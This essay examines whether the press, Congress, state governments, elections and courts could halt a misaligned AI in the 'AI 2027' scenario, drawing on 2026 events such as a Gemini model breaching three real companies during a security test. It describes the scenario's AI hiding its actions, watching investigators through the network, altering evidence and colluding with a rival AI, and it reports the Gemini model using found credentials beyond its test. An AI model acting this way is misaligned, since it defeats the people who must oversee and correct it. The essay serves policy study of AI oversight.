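Reporters have already exposed AI incidents that companies had not made public. In May 2026, one of Google's Gemini models entered the systems of three real companies during a security test. The Wall Street Journal revealed this, according to Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026). An outside firm, Irregular, ran the test and mistakenly left internet access open, and the model's fictional target shared its name with a real company. The model guessed its way into one company's service and used login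 details it had found online to enter the other two. Irregular told Google at the end of July. Google notified the authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, but did not tell the public until the Journal asked in September.

Google confirmed the break-ins that same week. It said it hadn't needed to disclose them because they had done no harm, and compared them to a bug bounty, in which companies pay outsiders for finding security flaws. Jack Cable, who runs an AI security company, replied that models were "doing actual cyberattacks."

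So a newspaper can still force an admission from one of the richest companies in the world by asking questions. But the admission came about four months after the test, which is roughly the time between Agent-4's arrival and the end of 2027. The Journal also had advantages that a reporter investigating Agent-5 would lack. Irregular knew what had happened and didn't work for Google, and any of the three victims might have noticed something. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had already disclosed incidents in Irregular's tests, so a reporter would naturally ask whether Google had one too. Agent-5 first runs inside OpenBrain, where no outside firm tests it in the race ending, and it takes care not to leave victims who can complain.

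The break-ins are confirmed, but the public has to rely on Google for what the model believed and why it stopped. Google says the model stopped each time it realized the systems were real. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports a Google executive saying the model believed the sites were part of its test. Both could be true if the model realized the systems were real only partway through, but a reporter would need the logs to check.

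### Many outlets, few sources

Thousands of news organizations compete with each other, and many are outside the United States, so it is hard to see how Agent-5 could win over all of them. When British officials made the Guardian destroy the computers in London that held Snowden's files, the paper kept reporting from New York, where it had another copy. In the scenario, foreign papers would be especially keen to embarrass OpenBrain because of how it had treated their governments. Agent-5 is therefore unlikely to have captured the media by the end of 2027, whatever happens after its public release.

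But all these outlets would depend on the same few sources. Papers in many countries published Snowden's documents, and none of them would have had the files without him. Agent-5 doesn't have to win over foreign editors if nobody in the silo has anything new to send them.

China is the main alternative source, but without its spies it has little inside knowledge of what Agent-4 became. Chinese propaganda bots also helped stir up the October backlash, which would make a Western editor wary of a Chinese tip. In 2028 the Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, works out exactly what Agent-5 is doing, but it makes a deal with Agent-5 and keeps quiet.

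That answers the objection for 2028 and after. It works less well for November and December 2027, when the Committee's four dissenters and the people who wrote the urgent memos are still around and still worried. Their complete silence is the least believable part of how *AI 2027* treats the press, and a second story before the end of the year seems more likely than not. It might have strengthened the public's wish for talks with China, but it would have repeated much of the October article to a White House that believed it had already dealt with the problem. To stop Agent-5, a newspaper would probably have had to show that OpenBrain's fixes hadn't worked, and no human at OpenBrain knew that.

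## Congress, state legislatures and elections

Unlike a newspaper that publishes OpenBrain's memo, Congress can make the company's CEO answer questions under oath. In October 2027 it subpoenas administration officials, OpenBrain executives and members of the alignment team, but *AI 2027* never mentions the subpoenas again.

Footnote 48 calls Congress too slow, too divided or deferential, and too far out of the loop. This is plausible, but Congress has sometimes acted within days, voted almost unanimously or defied a President, so the claim needs checking against Congress's record.

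### What Congress can compel

| Tool | Who has to agree | What happens to someone who refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Letter, or invitation to a hearing | One member, or a committee chair | Bad publicity |
| Subpoena | A committee chair or a majority of the committee | The chamber can hold the person in contempt, then ask the Justice Department to prosecute or a court to step in |
| Ban on spending | Both chambers and the President, usually in a bill that he needs | Officials who spend the money anyway break the law |
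| Statute | Both chambers and the President, or two-thirds of each chamber without him | Whatever penalty the law sets, if the executive branch enforces it |
| A chamber's own rules | One chamber, or the officers who run its computers | Members and staff lose access |

Congress would have to pass a law to order OpenBrain to switch off Agent-5, and most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. A spending ban could stop the Defense Department from using Agent-5, but it would affect OpenBrain less, because the company already has $35 billion in revenue in 2026. Either chamber can arrest a witness who defies it, but neither has done so since the 1930s. To make witnesses comply, Congress instead relies on judges or on the Justice Department, which answers to the President.

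### What probably became of the subpoenas

Administration officials could refuse to testify before Congress. In April 2019 the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, to testify about President Trump's conduct during the Russia investigation. The White House told him not to appear. The committee sued, the courts issued conflicting rulings, and McGahn finally testified behind closed doors in June 2021, after Trump had left office. If an official subpoenaed in October 2027 held out for as long, Congress would not get the testimony until the end of 2029.

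Private companies can also stall Congress. A Senate subcommittee subpoenaed the head of the classified-ads site Backpage in October 2015, and needed a 96–0 vote of the full Senate and ten months to get a court order enforcing the subpoena. OpenBrain's executives would more likely appear and reassure Congress, as they reassured the President in August.

The alignment researchers want to talk, and a subpoena would help them, because they could then say that Congress had made them testify. Much of what they know is secret, but members of Congress don't need security clearances, and committees often meet in closed session. Congress can hear testimony quickly. Frances Haugen testified to a Senate subcommittee in October 2021, three weeks after the Wall Street Journal began publishing documents she had taken from Facebook.

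The most likely outcome is that some researchers testify in November while the officials delay. The researchers would make the same case that had just failed before the Oversight Committee, and the evidence would look weaker by then. If a senator asked whether Agent-4 was still showing the warning signs, they would honestly have to say no. Congress would still be a better audience than the Committee, since OpenBrain's leaders have no seats in it. But even if the researchers convinced Congress, it would still have to pass a law, which it failed to do after Haugen's testimony. A children's online safety bill that followed her testimony has stalled repeatedly, according to AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026).

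### Congress is fast when the President asks

Congress can act quickly in a crisis, so the general claim that it is too slow is wrong. In September 2008, with banks failing, the Treasury Secretary sent Congress a three-page plan for a $700 billion rescue. The House rejected a longer version on September 29, stock prices plunged the same day, and Congress passed a revised bill on October 3, thirteen days after it received the plan. In 2001, Congress authorized military force three days after the September 11 attacks.

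In both cases the President wanted the money or the power. To stop Agent-4, Congress would have to take something away from a President who wants to keep it, which it has done before. In June 1973 it attached a ban on bombing Cambodia to a spending bill. President Nixon vetoed the bill, but he needed money to run the government, and within days he accepted a version that ended the bombing in August.

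A more recent example is the law requiring the Justice Department to release its files on Jeffrey Epstein. In September 2025 a House member filed a petition to force a vote on releasing them, against the wishes of the President and the Speaker. The petition got enough signatures in November, and the House passed the bill 427–1. The President, who had by then changed his mind, signed it eleven weeks after the petition began. The department then missed the law's 30-day deadline for much of the material. At the same pace, a petition begun in mid-October 2027 would produce a law at the end of the year.

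The best vehicle for a faster law would be the annual defense bill, which Presidents rarely veto. It became law between December 18 and 23 each year from 2023 to 2025. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push by both parties to attach limits on chip exports to that year's bill. In 2027 a similar coalition could try to add a ban on using Agent-4 and its successors. The coalition would have to hold together through a period of extraordinary optimism, and the ban would take effect just as the scenario's last chance ran out.

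The response to the Hugging Face attack of July 2026 shows how fast Congress moves on AI without the President's help. OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on July 21, and House members introduced two relevant bills on July 23. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared House committees, but none had reached the House floor, as Saxena reported. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing called "Rogue AI" on September 30, ten weeks after the disclosure. It ended with no agreement on next steps, according to Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*. If a hearing on the October 2027 leak took as long to arrange, it would fall around Christmas.

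Congress also passed the 2008 rescue in response to a visible emergency. Members could watch the market fall while they argued, and many changed their votes because of it. OpenBrain's critics have only a memo, and Agent-5 takes care to avoid any emergency that would make Congress hurry.

### What Congress gets to see

For the most sensitive covert operations, the law lets the President inform only eight members of Congress: the party leaders and the senior members of the intelligence committees. Even members who hear a secret may be unable to judge it. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote by hand to the Vice President about the secret warrantless wiretapping program that the New York Times would expose in December 2005. He said he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and couldn't evaluate the program without consulting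 staff or lawyers, which the secrecy rules prevented. He could do little more than keep a copy of the letter.

OpenBrain's silo excludes even those eight members. If the White House let them in after the leak, they would be in Rockefeller's position. They would get an hour's briefing on probes and random noise and have nobody independent to ask about it.

A committee with staff, time and access to documents can do much better, but it may still have to work on the premises of the agency it is investigating. In 2009 the Senate Intelligence Committee began examining the CIA's detention and interrogation program. The CIA made the committee's staff work in a building it controlled, on computers it had provided. In January 2014 the agency's director told the committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, that the CIA had searched those computers after the staff obtained an internal review the agency hadn't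 meant to give them. He later denied that the agency had hacked the Senate. In July the CIA's inspector general found that five employees had improperly gained access to the committee's files, and the director apologized. The committee published its summary that December, more than five years after it started, when the program was already over.

Senate staff investigating OpenBrain would probably have to read its most secret records on the company's own network, because OpenBrain would be unlikely to send them to Capitol Hill. Agent-4 runs security on that network and could follow every search the staff made. When the CIA monitored Senate staff, it had to use its own employees, whom an inspector general could question afterward.

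Congress struggled to get information from OpenAI in 2026, even though the victim of the attack cooperated. House members asked OpenAI for its internal incident logs by August 24 and received only some of them, a week late, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). On September 9, Senator Josh Hawley, the Republican chair of a subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to the company with 16 questions to answer by October 1 (Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*).

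Hawley's letter relied heavily on a report by three outside researchers who spent six days at OpenAI. He complained that they couldn't query the internal model involved in 95 percent of the attack activity, and that OpenAI had redacted important details about it, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). OpenAI's spokesman answered that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. Hawley had sent a letter, not a subpoena, and Greg Casar, a Democrat pressing the company in the House, couldn't issue one because he was in the minority. The episode is therefore better evidence of how much a company will volunteer than of what Congress could force it to disclose.

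### Congress and its own AI assistants

In 1995 Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had given members technical advice. In November 2026 more than two dozen House members formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to work out what went wrong when an AI system malfunctions. Lau and colleagues report that it will draw on members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies. In the scenario, many people in those positions would be asking Agent-5 for answers by December 2027.

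Members of Congress could refuse to use Agent-5. Each chamber controls its own computers, so it could ban Agent-5 from its offices without the other chamber's vote or the President's signature. This would be the quickest useful step Congress could take, useful because it would protect the judgment of the people who have to make every later decision. In March 2024 the House barred staff from using Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, because it might leak data. But in September 2025 the Speaker announced that members and staff would get Copilot after all. Agent-5 is far more useful than Copilot, and it comes with assurances that it can handle secrets.

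In a note to the race ending, Kokotajlo and Lifland say that some people refuse to use Agent-5. Others call them luddites or dinosaurs, and they lose out to rivals who take its advice. In Congress that process would take longer than a few weeks, because no member faces voters again before 2028. Most of the 535 members wouldn't have access to Agent-5 in December, since the scenario limits it to the most powerful, so it would have had no chance to charm them. It wouldn't need to, because a handful of leaders decide which bills come to a vote.

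### Whether the new bills would reach Agent-5

Several bills from 2026 would give someone the power to stop an AI. If Congress passed them in time, it wouldn't have to improvise in October 2027. But the bills differ in whether they would apply to a model that OpenBrain keeps in-house.

The FRONTIER Act is the most developed of them. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23. They took it from their much broader draft, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). It covers developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and OpenBrain had already used many times that amount to train Agent-1. The bill provides for audits and incident reports, and it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that poses "an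 imminent catastrophic risk" (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

Covering "internal use" would close the loophole that kept Britain's institute away from Agent-3. In November, Trahan was reworking the bill to add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models, which is OpenBrain's main business.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on the same day, seems tougher but wouldn't cover Agent-5 in 2027. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But it applies only to systems that a company offers to others, and OpenBrain doesn't release Agent-5 to the public until 2028. It also applies only to incidents outside structured testing. Broadband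 Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI hadn't released. As written, the bill might not cover the kind of event that prompted it.

Both bills leave the decision to a member of the President's cabinet. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend Agent-4 with one order after the October leak. But the Secretary would work for a President who thinks he is winning a race and whose own officials sit on the Oversight Committee. Even with these laws in place, almost no one outside the executive branch could stop OpenBrain.

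The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public. OpenBrain would need permission to continue, and the pause would stay in place if officials did nothing. If such a law had been in force at the start of 2027, OpenBrain could not legally have built Agent-4. But this bill is the hardest of the three to pass, since Trump has repeatedly rejected calls for more regulation.

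### The 99–1 vote

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. The technology industry badly wanted the moratorium, so the vote is good evidence that Congress can unite on AI even against a powerful lobby.

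Senators who cared about children's safety, musicians' rights or the powers of the states could all vote to strike the same paragraph. Legislators in October 2027 also have different concerns, some about jobs and others about misalignment. They would find it easier to agree on a plain ban on Agent-4 than on a licensing system with hundreds of details, so the footnote is probably too pessimistic on this point.

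But the near-unanimous Senate vote left the law as it was, and stopping Agent-4 would require the Senate to change it. The vote also decided only what went into one bill, and the administration kept fighting the states by other means. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that directed federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws and withheld some broadband funding from any state whose rules were "onerous," according to Broadband Breakfast.

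Congress is as divided over what should be done as the footnote claims, and not only by party. Hawley wants AI companies to pay for harm their systems cause, which puts him at odds with most Republicans. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that he also said "no, no, no" to proposals backed by AI executives that he says would exempt the companies from antitrust law and let them help write the rules. Committees compete as well. Before the new Congress met, some incoming House chairs were already lobbying against a special AI panel because it would take work away from them.

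### State governments

State officials moved faster than Congress after the Hugging Face attack. By October 1, California's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI, and Iowa's was leading a group of 15 states seeking information from the company, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. The group included Alabama, Texas and Utah, so deference to a Republican President didn't stop Republican states from asking questions. A California subpoena could also reach OpenBrain, which has its offices in San Francisco. But a state attorney general has no right to see classified material, and OpenBrain could cite its Defense Department contract as a reason to withhold most of the important information.

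Many state legislatures wouldn't be in session after the October leak. California's, for example, normally finishes its work for an odd-numbered year in mid-September and returns in January. Governors could call special sessions, but otherwise states would have to rely on laws they had already passed.

The strength of those laws in 2027 depends partly on the White House. In February 2026 it wrote to a leader of Utah's senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports from large AI developers. The bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent but then died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law the same year despite the industry's request for a veto. The Utah letter shows that the White House might be able to spare OpenBrain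 from some state laws without a federal statute.

Congress could block state AI laws more thoroughly through pre-emption, in which a federal law displaces state ones. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on AI developers. If Congress set those federal rules and the administration then neglected to enforce them, nobody else could fill the gap. On November 19 Trahan published an outline that would instead make the federal rules a floor, so that stronger state laws survive. Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes. For a case like OpenBrain's, a floor would be much safer because it leaves at least one set of enforcers who don't answer to the President.

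### The elections of 2026 and 2028

The November 2026 midterms gave Democrats at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers strongly influenced their vote. Democratic Senator Ed Markey predicted that the new majority would issue a large number of subpoenas.

This considerably weakens the "deferential" part of the footnote for 2027. The President's opponents will run every committee in both chambers, so they can issue subpoenas, hold hearings and refuse to pass spending bills. They still can't make law alone, because they need four Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and overriding a veto would take another seven there and about 31 in the House. A President determined to keep Agent-4 running would probably succeed.

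It is also unclear what the voters wanted. The exit poll combined AI and data centers in one question, and voters in the same elections passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centers, by Crowell & Moring's count. People who vote against a data center may be thinking of their electricity bills rather than AI. Limits on new data centers might slow an AI company over several years, but they wouldn't affect OpenBrain in October 2027, because the computers that run Agent-4 are already switched on.

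The next federal election after the leak is in November 2028, about eleven months after humans lose their last plausible chance to keep control. The race ending skips this election. Its outcome might well not have mattered by then, since Agent-5 is advising politicians and the public is getting rich. But the Constitution bars a President from winning a third term, so if the President in the story is in his second, a new President who hasn't staked their reputation on trusting OpenBrain will take office in January 2029. Agent-5 can't postpone the handover and would have to win over the new President too.

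The 2028 presidential campaign might matter more than the election itself. Candidates start campaigning a year or more ahead, so in November and December 2027 a dozen or so of them would be touring Iowa and New Hampshire, looking for an issue. In the scenario, AI is unpopular, a newspaper has just reported that an AI is out of control, and most Americans want talks with China. Some candidates would surely promise to shut Agent-4 down, and reporters would ask the rest whether they agreed. None of them could order a shutdown, but they would make it harder for the White House to say that it had dealt with the problem. The scenario describes a cheerful December with friendlier, less partisan politics, which is difficult to reconcile with a primary season.

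### When OpenBrain's rivals want a law

In July 2027, OpenBrain's American competitors see that they are falling behind and push Congress or the White House for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain. By then OpenBrain has the President's support, and the competitors' effort fails.

OpenBrain's rivals might have done better if they had started earlier or been closer to the lead. In a later scenario on the AI Futures Project's blog, several companies compete for the lead and Congress does legislate. Competition would help with several of Congress's weaknesses. Rival companies employ people who can read an alignment memo and explain it to a senator, so Congress would have technical advice that didn't come from OpenBrain. They can also pay for lobbyists, and they can argue that stopping one reckless company wouldn't let China win the race, because the others would still be competing.

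Rival AI companies would want a law that suited them, which is what Hawley objected to in 2026. If their own AIs were misaligned, those AIs might help write it. But in October 2027, a law that rivals supported out of self-interest to hold back the leading company would have had much the same effect as a wise one, as long as it covered the company's unreleased models.

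## The courts, which the story leaves out

If OpenBrain had broken an existing law, a judge could have ordered it to stop, even if Congress hadn't acted and the President objected. But judges can't start cases themselves, and in *AI 2027* nobody sues.

A lawsuit against the use of Agent-4 or Agent-5 would need a plaintiff with the right to sue, a law that somebody has broken, and evidence. The judge would then have to order the model shut down, and OpenBrain and the government would have to obey.

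### Who could sue

Nobody can sue in federal court merely because a company is doing something dangerous. A plaintiff must show standing, meaning that she has suffered an injury or is about to, that the defendant is responsible, and that a court order would help. The injury must also affect her in particular, which is hard to show when the danger is that everyone will die.

Federal courts have already rejected a similar case. In 2008 two men asked a court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it might destroy the Earth. The judge dismissed the case. In 2010 the appeals court that covers Hawaii and California agreed, holding that a speculative fear of future harm is not an injury and that the US government didn't control the collider. Unlike the two men, OpenBrain's researchers are right to fear Agent-4, but a judge reading a complaint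 in October 2027 might struggle to see the difference. The leaked memo would help, because it comes from the defendant's own staff.

Secrecy makes standing harder to prove. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance program, but in February 2013 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against them because they couldn't show that the government was about to intercept their communications. The details they needed were secret until Snowden's documents began to appear that June.

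Some plaintiffs would have a more ordinary injury, such as a lost job or a lost contract:

| Plaintiff | Possible claim | What winning would bring |
|---|---|---|
| A dismissed safety researcher | Retaliation for a protected disclosure | Her job back, or money |
| A rival AI company | An unfair Defense Department contract, or the seizure of its datacenters | A new competition, or its datacenters back |
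| A state | Breach of its AI safety law, or public nuisance | Fines, or possibly an order to remove the danger |
| The House or the Senate | Defiance of a subpoena, or spending that Congress has banned | Testimony, or an end to the spending |

The researcher's case wouldn't stop Agent-4, but her lawyers could use it to demand documents and question executives under oath. If she lost her job because the government had withdrawn her security clearance, however, judges would generally refuse to review the withdrawal, following a 1988 Supreme Court ruling.

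Rival companies have stopped Pentagon projects before. Amazon sued in November 2019 after the Defense Department gave Microsoft a cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. A judge halted the work in February 2020, and the department canceled the contract in 2021. OpenBrain's rivals would have more trouble. Kokotajlo and Lifland make the company's deal with the department an "other transaction" agreement, though they say they aren't at all confident about this detail. Such agreements escape most of the usual purchasing rules, and judges have disagreed about when a losing company can challenge one.

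The rivals would have a much better case if the White House carried out a contingency plan that it draws up in August 2027. The plan would use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government direct private industry, to take the rivals' datacenters and give them to OpenBrain. In *AI 2027*, this would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20 to 50 percent. Even if the rivals won, they would get back only their own datacenters, and Agent-4 would keep running in OpenBrain's.

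A state could ask for a shutdown more directly. California's attorney general can sue in state court to end a public nuisance, something that endangers the health or safety of a community. Federal standing rules don't apply in state court. OpenBrain would probably reply that it was doing the federal government's work and try to move the case to federal court.

Individual members of Congress almost never have standing to sue over a policy they dislike. A whole chamber sometimes does, but the executive would first have to defy a subpoena or a spending ban. Congress has not banned spending on Agent-4, and a subpoena fight can take a long time, as the McGahn case shows.

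All these plaintiffs would face the same gap in the law, because no federal statute in force in 2026 forbids a company from running a misaligned AI in its own datacenters. The best available claim may be under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside a federal agency's decision if it is arbitrary, for example because the agency ignored an important part of the problem. That description fits the Oversight Committee's vote fairly well. But the act doesn't cover private companies or the President, and judges who find a decision badly reasoned often send it back for a better explanation, which Agent-4 could write very well.

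### Courts can be fast

On April 8, 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. A district judge ruled against the seizure three weeks later. The Supreme Court also ruled against it, 6–3, on June 2, 55 days after the order, and Truman returned the mills at once. The Pentagon Papers case was even faster. The New York Times began publishing the papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, on June 13, 1971. The Nixon administration went to court to stop it, and the Supreme Court ruled for the Times on June 30, 17 days after the first article.

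In the scenario, Agent-5 becomes an adviser to the cabinet roughly two months after the leak. If somebody sued over Agent-4 on October 15, a ruling 17 days later would come on November 1, about when OpenBrain starts using Agent-5. A ruling 55 days later would come on December 9, which is late but perhaps still in time.

These cases moved quickly partly because the main facts were clear. Truman had seized the mills, and the courts had to decide whether he had the power to. A suit over Agent-4 would depend on whether the model was misaligned, which its own developers can't determine, and courts often take years to resolve technical disputes. But a judge can issue a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that prevents harm while the case continues, without resolving every fact first.

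A dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, shows that courts can still do this. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On February 27, 2026, the President told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Secretary Pete Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with Anthropic and ordered his department to label the company a supply chain risk.

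Anthropic sued in California on March 9, and Judge Rita Lin blocked these measures on March 26, again after 17 days. Her final ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), found on August 27 that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it. So footnote 48's general claim that the courts are too slow is wrong. They can act within weeks when a plaintiff has a clear injury, good lawyers and a law that supports its case.

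### How far judges defer to the government

Lin accepted that judges owe the government deference on national security, but she didn't think its actions matched its words. Days before Hegseth called Anthropic a threat, he had proposed using the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude, which implied it was essential. The day after the department finalized the label, a senior official emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo written after two of the three measures it was meant to justify.

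Hegseth had also used a different law against Anthropic, under which only the federal appeals court in Washington can review his decision. Anthropic filed a case there on the same day as its California case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the court's order of April 8, which refused to suspend Hegseth's decision. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, and they didn't yet decide who was right about the law. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, and sided with the military.

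At the hearing in May, two of the three judges questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The same two ruled on September 25, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), that the department had "ample support" for its decision. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court found it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her saying that a contractor must now agree to the Secretary's demands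 "or risk being designated a national security threat."

The two results don't strictly contradict each other. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law in the California case covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary," while the one in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person." But despite the government's loss in California, its restrictions under the law in the Washington case remained in force, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation*.

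The ruling may not last. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that covers every government contractor (CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it will probably rehear this one too.

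The Washington case is a bad sign for anyone trying to stop Agent-4. The judges were reluctant to make the military keep an AI it didn't want, and would probably be even more reluctant to take away one it considered vital in a race with China. The California ruling is also less encouraging than it looks. Lin protected a company from punishment, but she said that nobody disputed the department's freedom to choose its own AI supplier, and she didn't question the government's judgment about which models were safe to use.

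The Washington case was also slow. It took 200 days from filing to judgment, even though the court put it on a fast schedule after refusing to suspend the label. At that speed, a suit against OpenBrain would end in May 2028, so a plaintiff who lost the first request for a temporary order would get a judgment too late for it to matter.

### Evidence that only one side has

A plaintiff would need OpenBrain's internal records, and the government could try to keep them out of court under a rule from *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). In 1948 a military plane carrying secret equipment crashed in Georgia, and the widows of three civilians on board sued. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report. The Supreme Court sided with the Air Force, saying that a judge should not insist on reading a document, even in private, if the circumstances show a reasonable danger that it would expose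 military secrets. The report, made public decades later, described maintenance failures and revealed little about the equipment, though an appeals court in 2005 declined to find that the Air Force had lied.

The government can also use this state secrets privilege in a lawsuit against a private company. In 2010 the appeals court that covers California voted 6–5 to dismiss a case against a Boeing subsidiary accused of helping the CIA fly prisoners to secret jails, because going ahead risked exposing secrets. The privilege can apply even to information the press has already published. In 2022 the Supreme Court let the government block former CIA contractors from testifying about a CIA prison in Poland, because their testimony would in effect have confirmed its location, which the press had widely reported. The Times could print OpenBrain's memo, and the government might still stop the people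 who wrote it from testifying about it.

A judge might persuade the government to show her the evidence in private. She would then have to rely on one side's account, as judges on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court usually do. Congress created that court in 1978 to approve wiretaps of suspected spies and foreign agents. Government lawyers apply in secret, without the target's knowledge. From 1979 to 2012 the court turned down only 11 of nearly 34,000 applications, though its presiding judge said in 2013 that about a quarter of the matters in a recent three-month period had changed substantially during review.

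The court's weakness showed in the case of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. A different judge approved each of four applications to wiretap him in 2016 and 2017. In December 2019 the Justice Department's Inspector General reported 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications. The FBI had not told the court, for example, that Page had been an approved contact for the CIA and had told the agency about some of his meetings with Russian intelligence officers. An FBI lawyer had altered an email to say that Page was "not a source," and later pleaded guilty. The department admitted that the last two applications had lacked sufficient grounds.

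After reviewing Page's case, the Inspector General checked 25 other applications against the FBI's files and found apparent errors or unsupported facts in all of them, though the department later judged nearly all of the errors minor. The judges could hardly have spotted these problems, because the applications looked complete and nobody in the room had a reason to challenge them. The Inspector General's review of the Page case took almost two years and depended on files and witnesses that the FBI could not easily fake. With Agent-4, much of the evidence that a judge saw in private would come from records the AI had written or could alter.

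Anthropic's lawsuit shows how an opponent can challenge an official's claims in court. On March 17, 2026, a senior official swore that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or switch it off before or during a military operation. Anthropic disputed this, and his next declaration, a week later, omitted the claim. By August nobody disputed that the company had no access that would let it do either. The hearings were also open, and Parloff (2026) live-blogged the July one in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, so outside experts could follow the argument and point out mistakes.

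But Anthropic could correct the government because it had built Claude and understood it better than the Pentagon did. A plaintiff suing OpenBrain would understand the company's models less well than the company does. The people best able to contradict OpenBrain are its own alignment researchers, and the state secrets privilege could keep their evidence out of court. An outside professor could explain in general terms why models scheme, but she would have had no access to Agent-4.

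### What a judge could order

To get a preliminary injunction, a plaintiff usually has to show that she is likely to win and likely to suffer irreparable harm without it. The judge also weighs the hardship to each side and the public interest. Environmental groups said the sonar the Navy used in training off California harmed whales, but in 2008 the Supreme Court lifted restrictions on its use. The Court stressed that irreparable harm must be likely, not just possible, and gave great weight to the Navy's view of what its training needed.

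This test works poorly for extinction risk. A judge who thought there was a 5 percent chance that Agent-4 would kill everyone might reasonably consider that risk worse than losing a race to China, but 5 percent isn't "likely." The appeals court that covers California will accept a weaker legal argument when the plaintiff has far more to lose than the defendant, but it still requires the harm itself to be likely. The plaintiff could instead describe the injury as a present risk that no one had agreed to, though it isn't clear that judges would accept that.

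Recent limits on nationwide injunctions would still leave room for a court to order Agent-4 shut down. In *Trump v. CASA* (June 2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably can't block a government policy for everyone in the country, and should give relief only to the people who sued. But the majority allowed for cases where relief can't be limited to the plaintiff. If a woman sues her neighbor for playing loud music at night, the judge has to order the neighbor to turn it down, and the whole street benefits. Similarly, OpenBrain can't switch off Agent-4 for only one plaintiff. A fired researcher couldn't use this argument, because getting her job back would fully repair her injury.

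The order wouldn't have to name the President. In the steel case the judges ordered the commerce secretary to return the mills, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California took the same approach to restrain agencies that were carrying out the President's instructions. A judge in the scenario could order the Defense Department to stop using Agent-4 and order OpenBrain to stop running it. There would also be a way to shut it down, since officials and the company agree in August 2027 to have an emergency shutdown system for datacenters.

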